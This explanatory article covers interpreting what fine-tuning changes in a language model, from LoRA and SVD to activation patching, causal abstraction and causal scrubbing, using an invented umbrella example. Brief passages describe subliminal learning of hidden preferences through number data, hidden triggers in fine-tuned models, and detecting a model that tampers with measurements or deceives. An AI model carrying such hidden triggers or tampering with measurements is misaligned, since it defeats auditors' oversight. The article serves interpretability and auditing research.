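# Explaining what fine-tuning changed in a language model: from weight delta to output

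## How does a language model turn a sentence into an output, and what does fine-tuning change?

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while people use the model. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples. Developers use it to make a general model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, and researchers sometimes use it to give a model an odd habit to study. Fine-tuning produces a second set of weights, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones, matrix by matrix, gives the weight delta, or ΔW.

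Working out how the weight differences change a model's answers is harder than computing them by subtraction. This is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks' outputs by the computations inside them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. For fine-tuning, the aim is to predict where and how the fine-tuned model's behaviour differs from that of the base model, the one it started from.

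Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to recommend an umbrella whenever a user asks about the weather. This example and its numbers are invented, and it is small enough to work through by hand. When a user asks "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?", the base model replies with something about forecasts, and the fine-tuned model adds that the user should take an umbrella. We first follow the question through the base model, then ask where that difference could come from.

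### From a sentence to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Before the network runs, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Oslo question might become seven tokens, one for each of its six words and one for the question mark. (A chat model's input also contains tokens that mark whose turn it is.) The model then looks up each token's row in a large table called the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model whose vectors have 4096 entries, so the question would enter that model as seven vectors of 4096 numbers each.

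From here on, each of the seven positions has a running vector, its residual stream. The same model has 32 layers, each with an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer. Each sublayer computes a new vector from the current state of the stream and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, the vector at each position is the original embedding plus the 64 vectors added to it. Researchers describe this multiplying and adding as a layer "reading from" and "writing to" the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which popularized this view of transformers, stresses that the stream does no processing of its own. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition that the stream is the only channel through which components pass information across layers and positions. Any change that fine-tuning makes inside the layers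 can therefore reach the output only through these sums.

Activations are the vectors a model computes during a run. Unlike the weights, they change with the input. Much of the difficulty in explaining a delta comes from this difference, because fine-tuning changes the weights, while people observe the outputs that the weights produce through the activations.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and a head's output at position i is a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

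head output at i = Σ (j ≤ i) a_ij · W_O W_V x_j

Here x_j is the residual-stream vector at position j, and the attention weights a_ij are positive numbers that add up to 1. The head computes the weights by multiplying the vector at i by a matrix W_Q, multiplying each x_j by a matrix W_K, and comparing the results. Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula contains two separable operations. W_Q and W_K determine which positions the information comes from, and W_V and W_O determine what information moves and in what form it arrives. In the Oslo question, a head at the final question mark might give most of its weight to "rain" and so add a vector there that indicates a question about weather.

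The sum at each position leaves out later positions, so the vector at "rain" cannot contain anything about Oslo, which comes later in the sentence. Only the last position's vector can draw on the whole input, and the model's next token depends on that vector.

The MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron; many papers say feed-forward network) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function g to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix W_out. Each number that comes out of g is the activation of one neuron, and an MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, rewrite the layer as a sum over neurons:

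MLP(x) = Σ_u g(k_u · x) v_u

The dot product k_u · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The vector k_u detects a pattern, and the neuron adds v_u to the stream in proportion to how strongly that pattern is present. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes this arrangement as a store of keys and values. Sharkey and colleagues review the evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and that the same is true of attention heads. Early interpretability work had hoped to find one recognisable pattern per neuron.

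After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token. This gives every token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. A program then draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

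Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, with one term for the embedding and one for every attention head and MLP layer. Transformers also rescale the stream before each sublayer. Elhage and colleagues fold that step into the neighbouring weights, which is accurate only up to a scaling factor that varies with the input. *KnowledgeDebugger* describes applying the unembedding matrix early, to the residual stream at a middle layer, to list the highest-scoring tokens at that point.

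### What training changes

Fine-tuning changes only the entries of the matrices. The tokeniser, the number of layers and the order of operations stay the same.

In full fine-tuning, all of the model's weights may change. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) defines full fine-tuning as starting from the pre-trained weights and repeatedly following the gradient (the direction of change that most improves the score) to raise the probability of the desired answers, token by token. For the umbrella model, the examples would be weather questions paired with answers that mention umbrellas. The delta contains as many numbers as the model itself, which is 175 billion for GPT-3, the large model in the *LoRA* experiments.

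The training objective doesn't specify which weights should change. A change to W_Q or W_K could make the last position attend more to "rain". A change to W_V or W_O could alter what a head copies from that position without changing the head's attention weights. In an MLP, changing W_in alters what activates a neuron, and changing W_out alters what the neuron adds when it is active. Any of these changes could make the model mention umbrellas, and a trained delta usually contains a little of each.

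LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, narrows the options. Hu and colleagues suspected that the change a task requires is simple even when the matrices are large, and they built that guess into the method. The base matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, stays frozen. Training adjusts only two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns, and their scaled product is the delta:

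ΔW = (α/r) BA

For an input h, the adapted matrix returns W₀h + (α/r)BAh. The developer chooses α, which sets the scale of the update, and r, which caps its rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent pairs of input and output directions it contains. A full delta for a 4096 by 4096 matrix can have rank 4096, whereas a LoRA adapter often has rank 8 or 16. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training starts from exactly the base model. After training, the developer can add the update to W₀ and run the model at its original speed, or keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it in and out.

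A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B and A have 32,768 entries each, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same sizes in its example and gives the general count as r(n_in + n_out). For a whole model, *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reports 4.5 million trainable numbers at rank 4 (0.048% of the total) and 35.8 million at rank 32 (0.387%), with adapters on the attention matrices of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9B. Even with so few trained numbers, the update generally changes nearly every weight in the matrix, because the product BA in the 4096 by 4096 example still has 16.8 million entries and nearly all of them are nonzero.

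Whether so few numbers are enough depends on how much the model has to learn. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice for GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288, though they adapted only attention matrices. The most systematic comparison here is *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 post by John Schulman and others on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. They varied the rank from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each setting. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but it learned less efficiently when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a reward for each attempt instead of from example answers, rank 1 was enough. They disagree with Hu and colleagues' 2021 choice to adapt only attention matrices, because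 attention-only adapters did clearly worse than MLP-only adapters with about the same number of parameters.

These comparisons concern training loss and reward, but two deltas with the same loss may still have different effects on a model's other behaviour. For example, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that pick up a preference from data that never mentions it. A teacher model instructed to love wolves writes sequences of three-digit numbers, and a student model trained on the numbers alone then names the wolf as its favourite animal more often. With Qwen2.5-7B, the word "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of answers before training, in 20.8% after LoRA at rank 8, in 50.4% at rank 32 and in 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. The pattern varies with the animal and the model, and Llama 3.1 did not show it, so it would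 be rash to generalise. Still, the result seems enough to rule out treating a LoRA adapter as simply a compressed copy of the delta that full fine-tuning would have produced.

### A detector and a writer

LoRA's restriction has a side benefit for anyone who wants to explain the result. Thinking Machines split the product BA into r pieces of rank 1, one for each column b_i of B and the matching row a_iᵀ of A:

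BA = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + b_r a_rᵀ

They needed the identity for an argument about learning rates, but it also gives a way of reading an adapter. Take a single piece, b aᵀ, and apply it to an activation h. Because aᵀh is just the dot product a · h, a single number, the result is

(b aᵀ) h = (a · h) b

The piece measures how far h points along a, and then adds that multiple of b. So a is a detector and b is a writer. Whatever the input, this piece can add nothing except some multiple of b, and the only fact about h that affects the multiple is its reading along a. (The split between the two vectors is not unique, since doubling a and halving b gives the same matrix.)

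Suppose the umbrella model's activations have only three entries, fine-tuning changes one matrix by a single rank-1 piece with α/r = 1, and the "umbrella" logit equals the second entry of that matrix's output. If the detector is a = (1, 0, 1) and the writer is b = (0, 2, 0), the delta is a 3 by 3 matrix whose middle row is (2, 0, 2) and whose other entries are zero.

Suppose the question about Oslo produces the activation h = (1, 0, 0.5). The reading is 1·1 + 0·0 + 1·0.5 = 1.5, so the piece adds 1.5 · (0, 2, 0) = (0, 3, 0), and the umbrella logit rises by 3. A question about cooking, with activation (0, 1, 0.1), gives a reading of 0.1, so the piece adds (0, 0.2, 0), and the umbrella logit rises by 0.2.

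Softmax converts these higher logits into probabilities. If the other logits stay the same, adding 3 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20, so the word "umbrella" goes from a 1% chance of coming next to about 17%. After the cooking question, its odds grow by a factor of only 1.22, which raises a 1% chance to 1.2%. The fine-tuned model is therefore very slightly more likely to mention umbrellas in a conversation about soup, although none of its fine-tuning examples were about soup.

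That small leak occurs because the update, (a · h) b, has the form of one neuron's term in the MLP formula without the nonlinear function g. In a neuron, g can suppress small or negative readings. A rank-1 delta has no such threshold, so a reading of 0.1 still adds 0.1b to the output, and an activation pointing the other way, such as (−1, 0, 0), gives a reading of −1 and lowers the umbrella logit by 2. A description like "this piece detects weather questions" leaves out this graded response to other inputs.

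Real models are more complicated than this toy. Their activations have thousands of entries, and the unembedding column for "umbrella" combines all of them. An adapter usually contains several pieces in each of many matrices, and the added vector changes what later layers compute before it reaches the logits.

### Tools for weights and activations

Full fine-tuning does not produce separate matrices A and B, but singular value decomposition (SVD) provides a substitute. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, ordered from the largest strength σ_i to the smallest. Each detector v_i and writer u_i has length 1. The detectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writers. The umbrella delta has one piece, with strength 2√2, or about 2.83. In the student models of Nief and colleagues, the first piece of each adapter's product BA alone recovered most of the acquired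 preference at ranks below 64, even though the strengths did not drop sharply after it.

Unlike SVD, which operates only on weights, the other common techniques operate on activations, mostly by changing them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such interventions as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour, always on a specified range of inputs.

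A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to the activations at some layer, whatever the input. Researchers often compute it by taking the average activation over prompts that show some property and subtracting the average over prompts that lack it. Adding (0, 3, 0) to every output of the toy matrix would match the delta exactly on the Oslo question. It would also raise the umbrella logit by 3 on the cooking question, where the delta raises it by 0.2.

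Ablation means switching a component off to see which behaviour disappears. The researcher replaces the component's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Ablation is cleaner with a LoRA adapter, because switching the adapter off restores the base model, even at a single token. Nief and colleagues did this with student models that had trained under a system prompt (standing instructions ahead of the conversation) containing the name "Qwen". The students kept most of their preference for cats or eagles when the adapters were on only at the tokens of that name, and very little of it when the adapters were on everywhere else.

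Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Then they run it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrite one MLP layer's output, for example, with the saved version, and check whether the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". The two sentences share the same grammar and type of question, so a shift points to the part of the model that deals with the landmark, which ablation could not have separated from the rest. For fine-tuning, the two runs can come from two models. Nief and colleagues copied MLP outputs from a student with its adapters on into the same model with its adapters off, and the preference reappeared. The preference did not reappear when they patched only the last token before the answer, so they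 infer that attention has to carry the signal onward.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to address the problem that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild an activation h as a weighted sum of learned directions, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at or near zero for any given input. There are usually more directions than entries in h, for instance 16,384 directions for the 3,584-entry stream of Gemma-2-9B. Researchers then try to name each direction, or feature, from the texts on which it is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies of the technique and warn that a feature can have a sensible name, or be useful for controlling a model, even if the model doesn't use it in its own computation. SAE features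 are also not always the best way to control a model. In one benchmark they cite, which tested making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language, steering with a plain difference of average activations scored 84.5 and steering with an SAE scored 42.3, though the two methods also edited different layers.

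## What would count as an explanation of a weight delta?

In one sense, every weight delta is already a complete explanation, because adding it to the base weights reproduces everything the fine-tuned model does. More generally, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who has a neural network's weights already knows all the low-level causal facts about it, but that those facts don't give a person an understanding they can act on. An explanation that does has to leave out almost all of those facts, and it is hard to tell whether the result is a good simplification or only a plausible story.

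### Four claims about one delta

Researchers use the word "explanation" for at least four kinds of claim. To compare them, suppose the umbrella model has 32 layers and an adapter that changes matrices in every layer.

A description covers what the model now does, such as recommending an umbrella when a user asks about the weather, which the base model doesn't do. Anyone can check it by reading outputs. A claim about location identifies the components responsible for the change, for example "nearly all of the effect comes from one matrix in layer 12". A mechanism explains what those components compute. In the toy delta, the matrix takes the dot product of the activation with the detector (1, 0, 1) and raises the umbrella logit by twice the result. A prediction covers what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tried. If "What should I pack for Bergen?" produces the activation (0.5, 1,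 0.2), the dot product is 0.7, the logit rises by 1.4, and a 1% chance of "umbrella" becomes about 4%.

A researcher can have one of these without the others. Someone who has read a few hundred replies might predict that the model will mention umbrellas in response to the packing question, without examining the weights. Geiger and colleagues observe that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept but not how it uses it, so ablation can give a location without a mechanism. Even a correct mechanism may not yield a prediction. The reading of 0.7 depends on an activation that the base model computes, and a researcher who cannot anticipate that activation has to run the model to get it.

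Researchers can easily mistake a description for a mechanism. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) criticises the field for lacking concrete, falsifiable hypotheses and for assuming, without checking, that a few examples represent the whole. A researcher who calls the rank-1 piece a "weather detector" after seeing high readings on three weather questions makes that assumption. In the toy model, the name is slightly wrong because the piece also responds to soup.

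### Questions with known answers

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) frames the problem as a question-answering task called WeightDiffQA. The task is to take a base model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a question q about the differences between them, and answer q in ordinary language. Under this definition, accurate answers count as understanding, and the ability to answer any question q counts as comprehensive understanding. The questions can be about mechanism as well as behaviour, so for the umbrella model, q might be "What does M′ recommend that M doesn't?" or "Which layer is responsible?"

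Test cases are easy to produce in this set-up. Interpretability researchers often cannot score a method because nobody knows the true interpretation of the model. Here they can choose the answer first and then build a pair of models that makes it true. For example, Goel and colleagues pair the question "What topic have you been trained on?" with the answer "Harry Potter". They instruct an existing language model to reply like a Harry Potter fan, collect its replies to many prompts, and fine-tune M on them to produce M′. They built thousands of deltas this way. The same task also applies to a stranger's model whose training data is unpublished.

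However, the person who builds the test case chooses only the behaviour. Training sets the weights, so the answer key doesn't list which heads or neurons changed. "It recommends umbrellas" would be correct whether the change was in an attention head or an MLP layer. The answer may also leave out part of the behaviour. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter that could usually name a hidden topic, but a version trained to report the three-digit code that triggered the topic failed in all 100 cases.

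Building test cases with a known mechanism requires writing the weights deliberately, as in the toy delta. Goel and colleagues mention two such projects, Tracr and ALTA, which compile programs into transformers. Explanations of these networks can be checked against the known mechanism, but it is unclear how much the networks resemble trained ones.

### Scoring an explanation

Once a researcher has a hypothesis about a delta, they can build it into the base model in place of the real delta and compare the outputs. Call the result the explained model. The effect recovered is then

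effect recovered = 1 − E[KL(fine-tuned ‖ explained)] / E[KL(fine-tuned ‖ base)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_t P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over the possible next tokens t, and E is the average over a chosen set of prompts. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and large when tokens that are likely under P are very unlikely under Q. The score is 1 when the explained model gives the same probabilities as the fine-tuned one, 0 when the hypothesis does no better than assuming fine-tuning changed nothing, and negative when it does worse.

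If the vocabulary in the Oslo question is reduced to two options, "umbrella" and everything else, the base model gives "umbrella" a 1% chance and the fine-tuned model gives it 16.9%. Suppose a researcher has the right writer but misses the detector's third entry and thinks the detector is (1, 0, 0). The reading is then 1 instead of 1.5, the logit rises by 2 instead of 3, and the explained model gives "umbrella" 6.9%. The divergence from the fine-tuned model is 0.056 for the explained model and 0.331 for the base model, so the effect recovered is 1 − 0.056/0.331, or 0.83. The same hypothesis reproduces 67% of the rise in the logit and only 37% of the rise in probability, so a percentage means little unless its scale is stated. Geiger and colleagues treat KL divergence, logit differences and several other measures as legitimate ways to grade faithfulness, with the choice depending on the use.

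The choice of prompts matters at least as much. The faulty detector reads zero on the cooking question, so it recovers none of the real effect there. That effect is tiny, so the detector's score averaged over both questions is still 0.83. The steering vector that matches the delta on the Oslo question does much worse, because it is applied at the same strength to every other prompt. It scores 0.58 with one cooking question for every weather question, and −2.7 with nine.

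Two further tests concern parts of the delta. A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the researcher removes only that part. It is sufficient if the behaviour remains when the researcher keeps only that part. Nief and colleagues found that the first piece of each adapter recovered most of a student model's preference, which is a result about sufficiency.

Sufficiency and necessity don't imply each other. If fine-tuning had put the umbrella piece in layer 12 and an equally strong copy in layer 20, either copy might be sufficient on its own, so neither would be necessary. If instead a piece in layer 5 wrote a weather signal that only a piece in layer 12 turned into a recommendation, both pieces would be necessary and neither would be sufficient on its own.

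The full delta passes all of these tests perfectly, so an explanation also has to be brief. Researchers can measure its length in several ways, such as by counting rank-1 pieces, components or words, and none is obviously right. The explanation also has to be accurate on held-out inputs, meaning prompts that the researcher didn't use to form the hypothesis. Otherwise, a list of the prompts already tried, with the model's answer to each, would count as a good explanation.

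### Causal abstraction

Effect recovered compares only outputs, so a hypothesis that put the umbrella piece in the wrong layer could still score well if the final probabilities were about right. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm matches a network's internals as well as its outputs.

The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables with rules for computing each from others. The network may have millions of variables and the algorithm three or four. A researcher proposes an alignment, which assigns some part of the network to each variable of the algorithm, and then tampers with both in corresponding ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition for an exact match as

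τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level network and H is the high-level algorithm. Each intervention i on the network corresponds to an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm, and the map τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. Applying i to the network and then translating the result with τ must give the same answer as applying ω(i) to the algorithm directly.

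For the umbrella model, the algorithm might have a single inner variable, "Is this question about the weather?", and recommend an umbrella when the answer is yes. The researcher aligns that variable with the detector's reading, then runs the network on the cooking question but replaces the reading of 0.1 with the Oslo reading of 1.5. Setting the algorithm's variable to "yes" produces an umbrella recommendation, and the network's umbrella logit rises by 3, as it did for Oslo. This swap is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm supplies a prediction for each patch. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

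Large models rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as approximate abstraction. Researchers then have to choose between accuracy and simplicity. The yes-or-no algorithm leaves out the small rise in the umbrella logit on the cooking question, which a longer algorithm could include as an exception. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the simpler, less accurate algorithm may sometimes be the better explanation, for instance because it is more useful for prediction. In their view, the mismatch can then count as an error by the network.

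The researcher also has to find the alignment. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that someone who tests the wrong alignments may miss a structure that is there. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe an experiment in which a network had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, both matching or both mismatched. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Its intermediate steps did not line up with any sets of neurons, but after a rotation of the activation space they did line up with directions that mixed neurons. Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training.

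The main objection is that this flexibility can make the match meaningless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof rests on a few technical assumptions, chiefly that every layer preserves enough information to tell all inputs apart. They also trained such maps on a task that involves completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, so the accuracy evidently came from the maps rather than the models.

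One reply to this objection is to limit which maps are allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard define a match relative to a class of allowed maps. They compare the objection to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They think researchers have not yet found a causal variable in a pretrained language model that requires a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for nonlinear encoding is stronger, and they see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

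Both papers emphasise generalisation. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with entirely different names. It had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so testing only on held-out prompts of the same kind would have missed the problem. Weight deltas may also be easier to explain than whole networks. In a rank-1 piece, the detector comes from the weights themselves, so the researcher doesn't have to train a map that could itself introduce the answer. Interpreting the detector's reading as "weather" still requires evidence.

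### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Lawrence Chan and others at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis about a network by changing the network's activations in ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. The method makes as many of these changes as it can at once and measures how much performance drops.

If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the method replaces its activation with one from a randomly chosen input. If the component represents some value, the replacement comes from a different input with the same value. The method repeats this at every step, working backwards from the output, so a single run can combine pieces of dozens of inputs. If the umbrella hypothesis is "the reading records only whether the question is about the weather", the researcher can replace the Oslo reading with the reading from any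 other weather question. If a question about wind in Cairo gives 0.8, the umbrella logit for Oslo rises by 1.6 instead of 3, and the fall in performance shows that the reading also records something else, perhaps how likely rain is.

When researchers say that part of a model doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task. Later layers may still depend on its activations having a typical size and amount of variation. Zeros or averages would remove these properties, so Redwood Research use random activations from other inputs instead.

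They tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. On a scale where 100% is the original model's performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels, two broad versions of their hypothesis preserved 88% and 84%. A more detailed version that combined all their claims preserved 72%. They also tested the standard account of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by predicting "B" when "A" appears again after "A B". In a two-layer model, a simple version of that account preserved only 35%. Allowing the heads to compare three consecutive tokens, along with other amendments, raised this to 86%.

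Redwood Research describes three weaknesses in its own method, causal scrubbing. It cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the test data, so if every weather question names a city, a city detector passes as a weather detector. It permits swaps only between inputs with exactly the same value, which is awkward for a continuous quantity like the detector's reading. It can also accept a false hypothesis, for example one that omits a component that suppresses a behaviour, because removing that component makes performance look better than it should. *interpretability science*, a post on a researcher's personal site, adds that the percentage is a single average, so errors can cancel out.

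Redwood Research addresses the false passes by letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis wherever it would change the score most, to expose important omissions. For continuous quantities, they had begun work on a version that allows swaps between approximately equal values. They think a later argument could defeat any explanation, even one that has passed. That seems right, but it means a high score is evidence only about the alternatives somebody has thought to test.

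### How faithful, and how short?

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the causal scrubbing post, said in a later review of it that he thinks that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of what goes on in a model larger than a toy, and that such explanations are infeasible. The team's results with causal scrubbing helped persuade them to give up interpretability research. He advises people who work with model internals to measure whether their techniques help with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with a measurement, rather than how faithful their explanations are.

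One reply to his review pointed out that an explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up well under causal scrubbing. That result doesn't refute his claim about larger models. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked whether researchers might still identify the part of a model that does a task without labelling what each component computes. In the terms used above, this is location without mechanism, and it would be enough for some purposes. For example, a developer who wants to remove the umbrella habit needs to know which part of the delta to delete, and can check afterwards that the habit is gone.

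Whether prediction is enough without a mechanism depends largely on how much the untested inputs differ from the tested ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard follow the view that explaining something means being able to answer questions about what would have happened under different conditions. Someone who has only read outputs can answer such questions for similar prompts. Someone who knows the detector (1, 0, 1) can work out the answer for any activation, including those no prompt has yet produced. This helps most with hidden triggers, which are designed so that ordinary prompts don't reveal them.

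An explanation may also be too long for a person to understand. Redwood Research accepts that the computations inside powerful models may be irreducibly complex, and was partly interested in explanations that a computer could check and use without anyone understanding them. Such an explanation might help to detect a deceptive model, but it would not give a person the understanding that Geiger and colleagues ask for.

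A weight delta may be easier to explain than a whole model because the explanation can take the base model as given. "Whenever the base model represents rain, add a push towards 'umbrella'" is short because the base model already recognises rain. There is also always a short description of the training run, such as "fine-tuned on weather questions with umbrella replies", but nobody can use it to work out the model's answer to a new question without training the model or guessing.

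Even a short explanation with a high score may omit what an auditor most needs to know. Suppose the umbrella model has a second habit that appears on one prompt in 10,000 and drastically changes the output there, with a divergence of 5. If the other prompts are evenly split between questions like the Oslo one and questions like the cooking one, omitting this habit from the explanation lowers the effect recovered by only about 0.3 percentage points.

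## Why can the numbers in a weight delta not be read directly?

The umbrella delta was easy to read because we knew that the second output entry was the umbrella logit, and we knew the three-number activation for each question. A real LoRA adapter file contains two unlabelled grids of numbers, A and B, for every matrix it changes. The first difficulty is that very different numbers in A and B can produce the same delta.

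### Many pairs of factors for one delta

For any invertible r by r matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

because M⁻¹ and M cancel in the middle. The pairs (B, A) and (BM⁻¹, MA) therefore produce the same delta, and the model gives the same output on every input. Doubling a detector and halving its writer is the simplest case. At rank 8, M has 64 entries, and almost any values will do.

Suppose the developer teaches the umbrella model a second habit, recommending an apron when a user asks about cooking. To keep the matrices at 2 by 2, let the activation have one entry for weather and one for cooking, let the output have one entry for the "umbrella" logit and one for the "apron" logit, and set α/r = 1. Writing each row in its own brackets, training might produce

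B = [[2, 0], [0, 3]] and A = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

The first piece detects weather and raises "umbrella", and the second detects cooking and raises "apron". Now take M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], whose inverse is [[1, −1], [0, 1]]. The new factors are

BM⁻¹ = [[2, −2], [0, 3]] and MA = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

Their product is still [[2, 0], [0, 3]], but the pieces now suggest a different mechanism. The first piece has the detector (1, 1), so it raises "umbrella" for both weather and cooking questions. The second has the detector (0, 1) and the writer (−2, 3), so on a cooking question it cancels the first piece's increase to "umbrella" and raises "apron". Neither account is more correct, because the outputs depend only on the product.

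The same ambiguity makes comparisons between adapters unreliable. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between the eight numbers in the first pair of factors and the eight in the second is 0.87, although both pairs represent the same adapter. If the upper right entry of M is 10 instead of 1, the similarity falls to 0.17.

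Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity before they analyse an adapter. They use the SVD of the delta, which depends only on the product BA. Since the full product can have millions of entries, they avoid computing it. A QR decomposition rewrites B as Q_B R_B, where the columns of Q_B are perpendicular and have length 1 and R_B is only r by r. Doing the same to the transpose of A gives Q_A R_A, and then

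ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

Multiplying the SVD of the small middle matrix by Q_B on one side and Q_Aᵀ on the other gives the SVD of the whole delta. In the paper's timing test, this took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for computing the SVD of the delta directly. For the umbrella-and-apron adapter, both pairs of factors give a cooking piece of strength 3 and a weather piece of strength 2.

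Han and colleagues then trained a transformer that takes these pieces as input and predicts facts about an adapter without running the base model. They made 10,000 adapters for a set of school science questions, varying the training settings. The transformer's estimates of an adapter's test accuracy were off by an average of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.77 to 1.29 for networks that received the raw factors. They also made 10,177 adapters for an image generator, each from photographs of one celebrity, and predicted attributes such as grey hair. The transformer scored 50.4 on macro-F1, a scale to 100 that averages over attributes, and the best raw-factor network scored 15.6. When they fed the transformer raw factors instead of the SVD pieces, its performance fell close to that of the raw-factor networks. An earlier network, GLNet, handles the same ambiguity with specially built layers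 and scored 48.6, so the gain seems to come from removing the ambiguity rather than from the SVD.

The method did less well on other tasks. It scored only 5.7 at naming the emotions in the single text on which each of 20,000 adapters had trained, and a comparison of raw weights beat it at finding adapters for mathematical word problems. Even the good results are descriptions in the sense used earlier, because they show that the weights contain information about the training data and the adapter's accuracy but don't explain what any piece computes.

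The SVD has its own ambiguities. Reversing the signs of a detector and its writer together leaves the delta unchanged, though a fixed convention can settle which signs to use. Equal strengths are a bigger problem. If both habits had strength 2, the SVD could return a weather piece and a cooking piece, or one piece for "weather plus cooking" and another for "weather minus cooking", or any other perpendicular pair. Han and colleagues note this exception in their proof. Exact ties are rare in trained matrices, but near-ties make the directions sensitive to small changes in the delta. Adding 0.1 to each of the delta's two zero entries turns the singular directions by about 44 degrees if the strengths are 2 and 2.01, but by less than 6 degrees if they are 2 and 3.

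### Changes that cancel inside the network

The model's own matrices can also change without affecting its outputs. An MLP layer's output is a sum over neurons, so two neurons can be swapped by exchanging their rows of W_in and the matching columns of W_out. In attention, W_V and W_O affect the output only through their product W_O W_V, so replacing them with MW_V and W_O M⁻¹ has no effect for any invertible matrix M. The same holds for W_Q and W_K, although many models rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which restricts the choice of M.

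Neuron order is mostly not a problem for a single delta, because fine-tuning starts from the base weights and usually moves them only a little. Each neuron therefore still corresponds to the same neuron in the base model. The order matters when a researcher compares deltas from two base models trained separately.

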